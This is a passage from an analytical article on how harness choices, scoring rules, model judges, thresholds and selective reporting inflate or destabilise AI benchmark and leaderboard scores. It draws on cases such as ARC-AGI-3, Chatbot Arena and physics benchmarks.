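Messing also tried a fifth prompt, which left out the instruction to answer with a letter. Many responses were cut off before the model gave an answer. Messing excluded this prompt because the framework only compares prompts with the same task, answer format, reasoning level and scoring method. Counting the cut-off responses as wrong would have raised the prompts' share of the variance from 2.7% to 70%.

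That decision explains most of the apparent conflict with Parupudi's results. Under Messing's rule, the digit template and likelihood scoring would not count as equivalent to the reference, and templates that never ask for a letter would be doubtful. With only the reference template in its six option orders, the range for gemma4-31b shrinks from 58 points to 1.3, about the same as the 1.4 points between Messing's four prompts. Neither study is wrong about its own configurations, but a figure for "prompt sensitivity" means little without a list of the prompts the researchers allowed.

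### Agents and their harnesses

Benchmarks for agents have far fewer items. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks, which a model carries out by typing commands into a computer. Messing reanalysed 22,198 attempts by 17 models under six harnesses. The leaderboard's error bars reflect only the variation between repeated runs of the same tasks, and they separate four of the 16 pairs of models with neighbouring ranks. All 16 pairs overlap under Messing's wider error bars, which also allow for the choice of tasks and for some models doing better with some harnesses, an effect with a standard deviation of 3.5 points.

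The small number of tasks, as well as the harness, contributes to the overlap. With only 89 tasks, the score of a model that solves half of them has a standard error of 5.3 points.

These figures suggest that a developer who picks the best of the six harnesses for a model could gain about 4.4 points over the average harness, assuming the real differences follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. But the developer sees only measured scores, which include noise. If any two harnesses give different results on a fifth of the tasks in a single run, the noise is about 3.4 points, nearly as large as the real differences. The winning harness will then appear to lead the average by about 6 points, and roughly half of that lead will disappear on new tasks.

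Agent benchmarks are much closer to EEG decoding than multiple-choice tests are, in that they combine few items with many settings that can make a real difference. Shrinking a multiple-choice test has a similar effect. When Parupudi cut the 3,679 questions to a random 100, the number of models that could come first rose from four to about five.

### What developers disclose

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) is the fullest recent account of a changed harness. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, and its score depends on how efficiently a player solves them. OpenAI's researchers were puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol had an official score of only 7.8%, so they looked at some of the model's attempts.

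They found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, which summarises older parts of the conversation instead of deleting them. It also set the limit at 175,000 tokens instead of characters, which it says makes little difference here. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

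OpenAI points out that its own products use the same settings, which is a good reason for both changes. However, it does not say which games the attempts came from, and it reports the improvement only on the public games. Its researchers also looked for faults because the score was low, and they would not have had that reason to look for a fault that raised it. If developers investigate only disappointing results, their published scores will be too high on average, even when every correction is sound. OpenAI mentions that a low public score had led it to discover a harness that dropped the model's reasoning before.

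Later results leave little doubt that the gain was real. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, compares both kinds of harness on the benchmark's semi-private games, which are separate from the public ones. OpenAI's next model scored 62.7% at best with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that kept its reasoning and used compaction. The second harness scored more than 35 points higher at every level of reasoning effort.

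ARC Prize now publishes both scores because they measure different things. The standard harness compares models under the same minimal conditions, and the other shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. A table that mixes the two can mislead. OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and notes in a footnote that Astra used a different harness. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, overstates the harness's role, since Astra's 62.7% on the standard harness was still eight times its predecessor's score. Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, reports 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 with its own harness.

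A harness can also fit particular games too closely. According to the website Noqta, ARC Prize tested a harness built for specific public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one game and 0% on another. Noqta reports that ARC Prize bans harnesses made to solve the benchmark but permits general settings that any customer can switch on.

The footnotes to the Astra announcement disclose several other changes.

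| Benchmark | Disclosed change | Stated reason or basis |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 1.1 (software) | Extra coding instructions for Astra | Similar to its instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding product; "not optimized for the eval" |
| OSWorld 2.0 (computer use) | Only tasks that work offline | None beyond the lack of internet access |
| ExploitGym (cybersecurity) | No six-hour limit for the two OpenAI models | To measure full ability; little effect, according to OpenAI |
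| BenchCAD | Three modifications behind Claude's scores | Left to Anthropic's own documentation |

Only the FrontierCode note addresses whether the benchmark guided the change. The added instructions tell the model to avoid unnecessary test files, reuse existing code and aim for "clean, mergeable code". Because they resemble what Codex users get, the score may be a fair measure of the product. But OpenAI attaches the footnote only to Astra's scores and gives no result without the instructions, so readers can't tell how much the instructions contributed to Astra's lead of nearly six points over GPT-5.6 Sol on the main set. A prompt can also be selected without being optimised, if someone runs the test with and without it and keeps the higher score.

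The announcement also states that each score is the maximum at any level of reasoning effort. Taking the maximum biases every score in its tables slightly upward, an effect known as the winner's curse. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra scored 98.6% at the highest effort and 99.9% two levels lower, while the other four levels gave 96.7% to 98.4%. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* that a draft for journalists gave 98.6% and the published version gave 99.9%. OpenAI replied that it always verifies results before publication and that such adjustments are normal. The two figures match ARC Prize's results for different effort levels, so the company may simply have switched to the best one. More reasoning should not normally make a model worse, which suggests that some of the extra 1.3 points was luck.

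Limits on turns can matter more. On a test OpenAI built from 20 recent browser vulnerabilities, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5% with a limit of 300 turns and 11.5% in a run that hit fewer limits. Forlini found that the announcement first gave the lower figure and then the higher one. OpenAI said it was considering a return to 5.5% because the higher result came from a reasoning level that customers could not buy. Astra's 39.0% was far ahead of both figures, but the reported score for GPT-5.6 Sol, the older model, had doubled without any change to the model and might be reversed.

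Evaluators also have to choose how to handle refusals. OpenAI left Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 out of three biology and chemistry benchmarks because the models refused most of the questions. On a health benchmark, it let Claude Opus 5 answer whenever Fable 5.1 refused. Both decisions are reasonable, but the second produces a score for the two models combined.

For the BenchCAD modifications, OpenAI refers readers to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1. Such disclosures can be mistaken. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) corrected the account of its BenchCAD runs in the previous model's system card, which had described a grading change that the published runs did not yet include.

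## Scoring rules and model judges

A scoring rule is the procedure that turns a model's answer into a mark. Changing the rule, as in the BenchCAD runs, alters the marks but not the answers. It is the easiest part of an evaluation to revise once the results are in, because the evaluator can apply a new rule to saved answers without running the model again.

| Scoring rule | How an output becomes a mark | What an evaluator can change afterwards |
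|---|---|---|
| Exact match | A program compares the output with a reference answer, character by character | Which differences to ignore, such as capitals, spaces or units |
| Answer extraction | A program (the parser) finds the final answer in a longer text, then compares it | Which formats count as an answer, and what happens if it finds none |
| Likelihood comparison | A program takes the option to which the model gives the highest probability | Whether and how to correct for an option's length |
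| Unit tests | The model's code has to pass a set of prepared tests | Time limits, and which tests to drop as faulty |
| Judge | A language model grades the output, often against a reference answer or rubric | The judge, its instructions and the pass mark |

Programs that compare answers often reject correct ones because of their form. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, give an example from the benchmark PHYBench. The reference answer for the tension in a rope was √6P/18, and GPT-5.6 Sol answered P/(3√6), which is equal. PHYBench's scoring program, which measures how much two formulas differ as written, scored the answer zero. Repairing such a program is clearly right, but it involves further decisions, such as how much rounding to allow, and the evaluator can see how each one affects the score.

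A rubric is a list of items that an answer should satisfy. The judge instructions in *PhysMaster* (2025), a paper about an AI system for physics research, count an answer as correct only if it satisfies every item. An answer that satisfies four out of five items earns nothing under this rule, but would earn 80% under a rule that gives partial credit. Either rule is reasonable, so an evaluator who has seen both totals can easily justify reporting the higher one.

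### Checking only the answers marked wrong

Suppose a team gets a disappointing score, rereads the answers that its program marked wrong, finds that some were right, and publishes the corrected, higher score. It would not have reread them if the first score had been good. Of all the choices in a benchmark, this one comes closest to what Gelman and Loken described, because the team runs only one evaluation and has good grounds for every correction, yet what it checks depends on the result.

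Let *a* be the share of answers that are really right, *β* the share of right answers that the scoring rule rejects, and *α* the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The expected score is:

a(1 − β) + (1 − a)α

Rereading every rejected answer corrects the right answers that were marked wrong (a fraction *β* of right answers) but not the wrong answers that were marked right (a fraction *α* of wrong answers). The score becomes *a* + (1 − *a*)*α*, which is higher than the true accuracy *a* by (1 − *a*)*α*. If *a* is 70%, *β* is 5% and *α* is 10%, the score before rereading is 69.5%, because the two kinds of error almost cancel. After rereading it is 73%, which is further from the true accuracy even though the team has corrected more than half of its marking errors.

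A held-out test set would not reveal this excess if the team marked the new questions in the same lopsided way. Eye movements in EEG decoding pose the same problem.

A low score may also prompt the check, as in OpenAI's review of the ARC-AGI-3 harness. If every parser has a fault that is equally likely to raise or lower the score by three points, a team that checks only after low scores will publish scores that are 1.5 points too high on average.

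### Re-marking in physics benchmarks

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI agents on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. It required numerical answers so that no judge would have to decide whether two formulas were equivalent. GPT-6 Astra, running in Codex with internet access, solved 49.

The evaluators initially marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. They rechecked those problems with the experts and found subtle errors in the original solutions. After the experts corrected their solutions, Astra's answers to those problems were all right. The paper does not say how many solutions were corrected, but each correction added two percentage points to Astra's score.

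The answer key also changed after the final runs, when an automated analysis of the answers showed that two of the questions did not fully specify their conventions. One asks for a series for π based on a formula with a parameter *N* but does not give its value. The key now accepts the results for *N* = 1 and *N* = 2, the values the agents had chosen. An agent that chose *N* = 3 and calculated correctly would fail the automatic check, so a footnote tells future users to check such answers by hand.

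The paper describes no similar review of answers marked right. This probably mattered little, because a wrong answer is very unlikely to match a reference value of several digits by chance. A wrong answer could match if the expert had made the same mistake, which is conceivable because some experts used AI tools to help solve their own problems. But the corrections were sound, and the final 98% is surely closer to Astra's true accuracy than the initial score.

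One-sided checking could have made a bigger difference in the study by Ansari and colleagues, who asked physicists to find out why models scored badly on six physics benchmarks. The team collected GPT-5.6 Sol's answers to 502 questions from four of the benchmarks. The original scoring accepted 252 answers and rejected 250. To save effort, the physicists reviewed only the rejected answers. They attributed 143 of the rejections to a faulty question or reference solution, 95 to the grading, and 12 to the model.

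Ansari and colleagues then dropped the 143 faulty questions and retested the models on the rest. This reduced the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of difficult questions written by experts, from 202 questions to 116. GPT-5.6 Sol had already been marked correct on 104 of those 116 in the earlier run. Its score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%.

Dropping faulty questions only when the model fails them inflates the score. On an exam with 80 sound questions and 20 ambiguous ones, a model might get 60 of the sound questions right, plus ten of the ambiguous ones because it happens to read them as the author intended. It would score 70% on the whole exam and 75% on the sound questions. If the reviewers removed only the ten ambiguous questions it got wrong, it would score 70 out of 90, or 78%.

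The procedure may also favour the model whose failures the reviewers examined. On the Humanity's Last Exam questions, GPT-5.6 Sol's lead over Claude Fable 5 grew from 0.3 to 3.0 points, although a 3-point difference on 116 questions could easily be due to chance.

However, one-sided review can't explain most of the improvement. On CMT-Benchmark, which covers condensed matter theory, experts checked all 50 questions regardless of the model's answers, repairing 29 and dropping one. GPT-5.6 Sol's score still rose from 61.0% to 87.2%, with the same judge before and after. The original benchmarks did understate what the models could do, but the corrected scores on the other four benchmarks may be a few points too high.

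The reviews also involved some judgment. Two people reviewed 196 of the 250 rejected answers. In 22 cases they disagreed about whether the model was at fault, and a third reviewer decided. The reviewers could see the model's answer and a preliminary review written by an AI, either of which might have biased them in the model's favor.

### Does crude scoring explain prompt sensitivity?

A scoring rule that rejects correct answers can also exaggerate the effect of a prompt, if some prompts lead the model to phrase answers in a form the rule doesn't accept. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that this causes much of the reported sensitivity to prompts. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each, and compared older scoring methods with a model judge that was given the correct answer.

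On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates under likelihood scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. The standard deviation was half a point when the model wrote an answer and a judge marked it. Hua and colleagues also measured how well the ranking of four open models under one template matched their ranking under another. The average rank correlation, which is 1 if the order never changes, was 0.30 with likelihood scoring and 0.92 with the judge.

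The case is weaker on GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions. For the same four models, the correlation rose only from 0.15 to 0.50. The paper also reports a correlation of 0.90 with the judge, but that figure includes three more models that have no likelihood result to compare.

The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the marking. A model under likelihood scoring never writes an answer, so switching to a judge changes the task as well, as it did in Parupudi's comparison. The cleanest evidence comes from MATH, a set of competition problems, where both methods marked written answers. The older method used a program that recognises equivalent formulas. The correlation was 0.96 whether the program or the judge marked the answers, so a good parser can apparently give results as stable as a judge's.

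Hua and colleagues also had people mark a sample of the answers. On 73% of the questions, the model was right under all 12 templates or wrong under all 12. They take this as evidence that templates hardly matter. But on about a quarter of the questions (nearly half on GPQA), the model was right under some templates and wrong under others. The total scores stayed steady because most of those changes cancelled out. The paper therefore provides strong evidence that crude scoring exaggerated how much prompts change benchmark scores, but much weaker evidence that prompts don't affect individual answers.

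### Judges without an answer key

The judge in that experiment only had to check whether an answer matched the correct one, which is fairly easy. When Hua and colleagues tried a second judge on ARC-Challenge, every model's average accuracy stayed within one point. Many judges have a harder task because they grade answers to questions with no single correct answer.

Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, tested such a judge on Arena-Hard, a benchmark that ranks models by comparing their answers in pairs. The experiment used fixed answers from two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini, to 500 coding and mathematics prompts. GPT-4.1 compared each pair twice, once in each order, and the average of the two verdicts counted as a win, a loss or a tie. The total score runs from 0 to 100, where 50 means the models are level.

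Yorke wrote eight sets of instructions for the judge by combining three choices: whether to use Arena-Hard's usual criteria or ones that put accuracy first, whether to ask for reasoning before the verdict or the verdict alone, and whether to describe the task as coding assistance or leave it undescribed. The judge ran three times under the default setup and twice under each of the others, all on a single day. The model version was fixed and the temperature was zero, which should make the output as repeatable as possible.

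| Compared with the default setup | Prompts with a different outcome | Change in total score |
|---|---|---|
| Same setup, run again | 21.2% | 0.5 to 1.2 points, up or down |
| Task described as coding assistance | 23.3% | +0.5 |
| Accuracy first | 26.9% | −0.5 |
| Verdict alone, without reasoning | 41.6% | −4.1 |

Most of the changes in the second and third rows would have happened without new instructions. Only 131 of the 496 prompts with complete results had the same outcome in all 17 runs.

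The total stays steady on a rerun because the changes nearly cancel. Between the first two default runs, 105 prompts changed outcome, 56 in favour of GPT-4.1 mini and 49 in favour of o3-mini. Close comparisons changed most often. Of the prompts that a separate run had scored as exact ties, 43% changed, against about 5% of those with the clearest winners. Yorke deliberately picked two models of similar strength, so the 21.2% is probably higher than for most pairs.

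When the judge gave only a verdict, the share of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%. This judge was much more consistent, changing only 5.6% of outcomes on a rerun, but that doesn't make it more accurate, since a judge that called every comparison a tie would be perfectly consistent. The verdict-only instructions also left out the request to write its own answer first and look for mistakes, so the missing reasoning may not be the only cause of these differences.

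One programming prompt included three worked examples, so the answers could be checked by running them. GPT-4.1 mini's program failed all three, and o3-mini's passed them all. Yet the default judge rated the failing program the clear winner in a May run, and the same setup gave the opposite verdict in August. Yorke presents this as a single case, not an estimate of how often the judge errs, but unit tests would have settled the comparison immediately.

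A developer could use this variation to raise a model's score without changing anything, by running the judge three times and publishing the best result. The best of the three default runs was 0.6 points above their average, slightly more than the gain from switching to the most favourable of the other seven setups. On Arena-Hard's own ranking of 28 models, the three runs put GPT-4.1 mini in 11th, 7th and 11th place.

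Unstable verdicts on single items do more damage when they become data for another analysis. Researchers now use language models to label large collections of texts, for instance by political slant, and then run statistical tests on the labels. Each combination of model and prompt produces slightly different labels and can lead to a different p-value, which is the forking-paths problem in its original form.

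Joachim Baumann, Paul Röttger and colleagues studied this across 37 labelling tasks in *Large language model hacking* (2025). According to Messing's summary, 31% of the hypotheses tested with labels from leading models led to incorrect conclusions when the model and prompt varied. Someone who chose the model and prompt in bad faith could reverse the direction of 68% of the statistically significant effects. The 31% is the better guide to an honest researcher's risk, since the 68% comes from deliberately searching for a reversal.

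### Safety rates with one judge and one threshold

Safety benchmarks often rely on judges too, because no fixed answer key can list every harmful response. Messing examined AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons that tests models for unsafe responses in 12 hazard categories. The analysis used 141 responses from four models to 36 prompts. Three language models judged the responses, using several wordings of the judging instructions.

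The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average safety rating. Disagreements between judges about particular responses added 16.7%, while the wording of the prompt contributed less than 0.5%. These shares are rough because there were only three judges, but all judge-related terms together made up 73% of the variance, and 68% to 83% when any one judge was left out.

Wording matters more than the 0.5% figure suggests for an evaluator who uses only one judge. A further 12.4% of the variance came from wordings that affected the judges differently, making one stricter and another more lenient. These effects partly cancel in an average over three judges, but not with a single judge.

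About 94% of the ratings were "safe", and the judges disagreed mainly about borderline cases among the rest. This makes a published rate of unsafe responses especially sensitive to the choice of judge. If a stricter judge marks three more responses in every hundred as unsafe, the safe rate falls only from 94% to 91%, but the unsafe rate rises by half, from 6% to 9%.

The threshold can have an even larger effect. Suppose a judge rates 1,000 responses for harm from 1 to 5, and gives 20 of them a 5, 40 a 4 and 60 a 3. The unsafe rate is 2% if only 5s count as unsafe, 6% if 4s also count, and 12% if 3s do too. A company that picks the threshold after seeing these figures can choose between rates that differ by up to a factor of six, and might have a reasonable argument for each.

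As with prompts, testing more responses doesn't remove the effect of the judge or the threshold. Messing found that standard errors calculated in the usual way, which ignore the choice of judge and prompt, were 53% to 70% too small in tests on safety and political ideology. (Yorke's 21.2% should not be added on top, because it comes from comparing pairs of answers of similar quality and not from classifying single responses as safe or unsafe.)

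A published unsafe rate therefore depends on the judge and threshold used. Two models' rates can still be compared if both were scored with the same judge and threshold, since the judge's general strictness affects both. Even then, the judge may treat one model's style of refusing more harshly, an effect that Messing's analysis doesn't separate out. If two companies used different judges, the difference between their rates may reflect the judges more than the models.

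Rechecking only the flagged responses is especially tempting here, because there are far fewer of them than responses that passed. Suppose a judge flags 60 of 1,000 responses, and the team rereads those 60, finds that 20 are harmless, and publishes an unsafe rate of 4%. If 2% of the 940 responses that the judge passed were also unsafe, that adds another 19, and the true rate is 5.9%, which is much closer to the judge's original 6% than to the published figure.

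## Reporting the best of many versions: leaderboards and automated search

A developer who cannot control the judge or the threshold can still enter several versions of a model and publish only the best result. Luck then inflates the top score, as it did with the 20 prompts in the earlier example.

### Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard that ranks AI models by votes. A visitor types a request, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor picks the better answer. Its operator, LMArena, turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the gap between two scores determines how often one AI model should beat the other. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of votes, and a lead of 10 points means winning about 51.4%.

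In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) sampled Arena matches from the three months before Meta launched its Llama 4 models in April 2025. They found 27 anonymous models from Meta, all active in March. Meta had another 16 on the Arena's separate image leaderboard. Google had ten on the main leaderboard, and academic laboratories had none. A developer could withdraw any of these models without publishing its score.

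Meta announced a score of 1417 for Maverick, one of the Llama 4 models, which put it second on the LMArena leaderboard. The software developer Simon Willison added a correction to *Initial impressions of Llama 4* after noticing that the score belonged to an "experimental chat version" and not to the Maverick that people could download. In a statement that Willison (2025) reposted, LMArena called the experimental version "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said that Meta should have made this clearer. When LMArena added the downloadable version, it ranked 32nd, according to *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

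That fall happened mostly because the experimental version was a different model, not because of selection inflation. Meta had customised it to please voters, and it would probably have kept most of its score on fresh votes. Meta's announcement misled readers about which model had earned the score. Some of the 1417 may also have been luck, but outsiders can't calculate how much without the private scores. Singh and colleagues didn't have those scores, so they estimated selection inflation with a simulation and an experiment.

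In the simulation, a developer tests an increasing number of variants and keeps the best. The paper reports a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another. These figures can't both be right, since testing more variants should bring a larger gain. The simulated variants also differ in true quality, so part of either gain would be real improvement.

The experiment is more informative. Most of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard. They entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B without telling LMArena they were identical. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points either way. If those are 95% intervals, the standard error is nearly 11 points, and the higher of two identical copies' scores will be about 6 points too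 high on average. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them, but some of that gap may reflect a real difference between the versions.

### The operators' reply

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objected that the simulated gain depended on a spread of scores that the researchers had picked arbitrarily. A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the simulation did not use the Bradley–Terry model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* now describes a simulation that does, so the 100-point figure is probably left over from an earlier version. LMArena itself estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

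LMArena also correctly pointed out that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlap, but this doesn't answer the criticism. The difference between the copies was noise, and a developer who publishes only the higher score is selecting the noise that favours its model.

On fairness, LMArena said that any developer could test as many versions as LMArena's system had room for, and that it had helped Cohere test nine that year. It also said it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. Willison replied that this skips the most interesting point, that a company can enter dozens of models, release the top scorer and quietly drop the rest.

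LMArena's strongest argument is that new votes reduce the effect of luck on a score. If a score combines the 3,000 votes that decided the choice with 3,000 later ones, an excess of 11 points falls to about 5.5, and with 27,000 later votes it falls to about 1. However, LMArena had been publishing scores once a model had 2,000 votes, counted from the start of private testing. A score published on launch day, when it gets the most attention, could therefore rest entirely on votes that had helped the developer choose the model. LMArena promised that if more than ten models had been in testing at once, it would label such scores "provisional" until 2,000 fresh votes had come in.

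### What 27 attempts are worth

Messing estimated the gain from luck alone by resampling 4,676 Arena matches. The table shows by how many points the best of 27 equally good versions would overstate its true score. The sample has a median of only 163 matches per model, so Messing also projected the results to 3,464 votes, the median for a model at launch.

| Who decides the matches | On the sampled matches | At 3,464 votes per model |
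|---|---|---|
| Human voters | 45 | 10 |
| One judge with one prompt | 56 | 41 |
| Three judges with five prompts, averaged | 32 | 7 |

With human voters, the excess shrinks with the square root of the number of votes. The projected 10 points are close to LMArena's 11, even though Messing presents the practice as "benchmark hacking" and LMArena was defending its leaderboard. Private testing of this kind inflates a launch score by the equivalent of winning a little over 51% of votes instead of 50%. That can change the order of close rivals, but it could not lift a mediocre model to second place.

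A developer whose 27 versions really differ may gain far more than 10 points, but most of the additional gain would be real, at least for the kinds of requests that Arena visitors make. LMArena similarly says that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model.

Testing many versions also gives a developer more of the Arena's requests to train on. Singh and colleagues raised a model's win rate on Arena-Hard from 23.5% to 49.9% by increasing the share of Arena data in its training from zero to 70%. LMArena objected that no people vote on Arena-Hard, so the result is weak evidence about the Arena. The improvement came from training rather than chance, so it would persist on new requests of the same kind, although Singh and colleagues found limited benefits on other tasks.

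The middle row of the table behaves differently because, as with the safety ratings, the effect of a single judge and prompt doesn't average out. With more matches, we learn more precisely what this judge prefers under these instructions, which may differ from what people or other judges prefer. Messing's two figures for a single judge imply that the excess would level off at about 40 points as the number of matches grew.

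A developer can gain some of those 40 points only by choosing the judge, since Messing attributes the largest share of the exploitable variation to overall differences between judges. A leaderboard that uses one judge for everybody removes that choice. The developer can still keep the version that the judge happens to favor, and that advantage would persist through any number of new matches under the same judge.

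### A top score that no team selected

A leaderboard's top score can be too high even if nobody tests anything in private. If 173 teams each enter one system, fixed in advance, each score is right on average, and a reader who looks up one particular system gets a fair estimate of it. But a reader who looks up the top system is selecting it for its high score, so that score tends to overstate the system's performance, an effect known as the winner's curse.

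Xu and colleagues estimated this kind of inflation at 0.9 points for SWE-bench Verified. The two leaders in February 2026 used Claude 4.5 Opus in different harnesses and were tied at 79.2%, which the correction reduces to 78.3%. The top score rose 13 times during 2025, by a median of 0.8 points, or four tasks, and seven of those rises were smaller than the estimated inflation.

Those seven records could still reflect real progress. Each new record replaced a top score that was also inflated, so some of the inflation cancels in the difference between them. Still, a gain of four tasks is weak evidence of progress, because if two systems get different results on 10% of the tasks, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 1.4 points.

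The estimate comes from a bootstrap, which treats the observed data as the whole population and draws new samples from them to see how much the results vary. For SWE-bench Verified, the method works as follows.

1. Draw 268 tasks at random from the 500, allowing repeats, and look up every system's result on each.
2. Rank all 173 systems on this sample.
3. Take the winner's score on the sample and subtract the same system's score on all 500 tasks.
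4. Repeat this 5,000 times, average the differences, and multiply by √(268/500), or 0.73, because scores on 268 tasks are noisier than scores on 500.

Each drawn task comes with every system's result, which preserves the correlation between the systems' results. Repeating the calculation for the systems in second place, third place and so on gives a separate correction for each rank.

An ordinary bootstrap would draw 500 tasks each time. The observed gaps between close rivals are partly luck, but samples of that size would mostly reproduce them as if they were real, so the same leader would win too often and the estimate would be too low. In smaller samples the noise is larger relative to those gaps, so close rivals change places more like they would if they were truly tied. If the samples are too small, systems that really differ also change places.

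The method assumes that the tasks are independent draws from one population. This is doubtful for SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from only 12 software projects. Xu and colleagues checked whether this mattered by keeping the mix of projects roughly fixed, and then letting tasks from the same project enter or leave a sample together. The correction stayed between 1.1 and 1.2 points in these checks.

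The proof also assumes that the systems fall into groups, with exactly equal true scores within each group and clear gaps between groups. Real systems don't fall into such groups, and the correction can be too large when the leader is well ahead. In an example with two systems whose true scores are 10 points apart, the winner's score is inflated by less than 0.01 points, but the method subtracts 0.18 points.

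In a simulation with known true scores, designed to imitate SWE-bench Verified, the correction reduced the average overstatement of the winner's score from 1.41 points to 0.21. Individual corrected scores were still typically off by about 1.5 points, compared with 2 points before. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction for the leader ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and the two largest corrections were on benchmarks with 50 tasks.

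The 0.9 points account only for luck in which tasks the benchmark contains. If a team had tried several harnesses on the same 500 tasks before submitting one, that selection would inflate its score further, and a table of final scores isn't enough to estimate by how much.

### A program that edits its own harness

Developers increasingly let software try different versions. In *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe a program that improves the harness around a language model, in rounds of four steps, without changing the model. They tested it on DeepPlanning, a benchmark in which an agent plans multi-day trips and is scored from 0 to 1. They used 48 tasks for the search and held out another 72.

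1. Run the current harness on the 48 tasks four times and use the average score as the reference.
2. Give a language model a report on the failures and ask it for two edits to the harness, such as a new tool or a change to the instructions.
3. Run each edited harness four times. Reject it if its average is more than 0.02 below the reference, or if certain kinds of failure become noticeably more common.
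4. Keep the better of the edits that passed, then run the new harness another four times to get the reference for the next round.

The extra runs in step 4 show how much of an accepted edit's score was luck. In three rounds with a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, the accepted harnesses had scored 0.316, 0.327 and 0.323. When Tian and colleagues reran them, the scores were 0.282, 0.288 and 0.305, on average 0.03 lower.

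These three rounds seem unusually bad. Choosing the better of two equally good candidates should inflate a four-run average by only about 0.006. Scores also drifted by up to 0.05 between nights, which may account for some of the drop. In the search with a larger model, Qwen3.5-9B, the three accepted harnesses averaged 0.378 both when the program chose them and when it ran them again.

The overall improvement was largely real. On the 72 held-out tasks, the final harness raised the score from 0.164 to 0.297 for the smaller model and from 0.323 to 0.442 for the larger one. With the final harness, the smaller model delivered a plan on 90% of those tasks, up from 55%.

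### How a lucky score blocks later improvements

Without the repeat runs in step 4, the score that got a harness accepted becomes the reference for every later candidate. Suppose a harness with a true score of 0.30 is accepted after a lucky score of 0.34, and the next candidate has a true score of 0.315. To pass, that candidate needs an average of at least 0.32, which it will get about a third of the time. If the program had run the current harness again and measured 0.30, the threshold would have been 0.28, and the candidate would almost certainly have passed.

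Tian and colleagues added the repeat runs after an earlier search got stuck in this way. One lucky result set the reference too high, and the program then rejected eight candidates in a row. All eight scored within noise of the reference, so some may have been real improvements. Noise can also cause a search to accept edits that are harmful or have no effect. In a search that ran each candidate once, four accepted edits together made the harness worse. One accepted change switched on a self-check whose instructions file did not exist, and the next reference score still rose from 0.221 to 0.225.

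Rerunning a harness on the same tasks removes only the luck that varies from run to run. If an edit happens to suit the 48 tasks, it will suit them again, so checking for that kind of luck requires tasks that the search has not used.

Hu and Tang measured how much this kind of selection inflates scores in a study whose design they fixed in advance. In their main experiments, small Qwen models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions for classifying questions, classifying bank customers' messages or solving school mathematics problems. In each round, the program scored four rewrites and kept the best one if it beat the current instructions. Every round used the same selection items. With 16 selection items, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 held-out items. The gap was 1 to 5 points with 256 selection items.

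The excess was especially misleading when the starting instructions were already good. In the runs Hu and Tang planned for this case, the reported gains for a newer model with 16 selection items were 12.5 points on question sorting and 14.1 on bank messages, but held-out accuracy fell by 2.2 points on question sorting and did not change on bank messages.

GEPA, the prompt-search program they also tested, produced real gains in some cases. With 16 validation items, its reported gain on question sorting was 38.8 points, of which 19.2 were real. On bank messages, its reported gain was 18.8 points, of which 1.2 were real. A user could not tell from the validation scores alone how much of either gain was real.

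It is less clear how much a search loses when a lucky score blocks later candidates. In Hu and Tang's main experiments, most rewrites after the first round made the instructions worse, and almost none of the late ones was clearly better than the current version, so there were few real improvements to block. Drawing new selection items every round stops an old lucky score from carrying over, but it did not raise final accuracy in the one setting they tested. Stricter rules for accepting a rewrite also didn't beat keeping the highest-scoring version.

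Hu and Tang scored the first and the latest instructions on 64 items that the search had never used, which took about a tenth as many evaluations as the search. This removed the bias in the reported gain and cut its typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. That error is still as large as many of the gains, and they estimate that measuring a gain of a few points would take a few hundred fresh items.

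## How large the measured inflation is and which claims it damages

Hu and Tang found large inflation in searches with 16 selection items and much less with 256. The main machine learning benchmarks of the 2010s had thousands of test items, and researchers who later checked them against fresh data found very little inflation, even after years of heavy reuse. This is the best evidence that the forking-paths critique matters less for AI benchmarks than for brain recordings.

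### New photographs for old benchmarks

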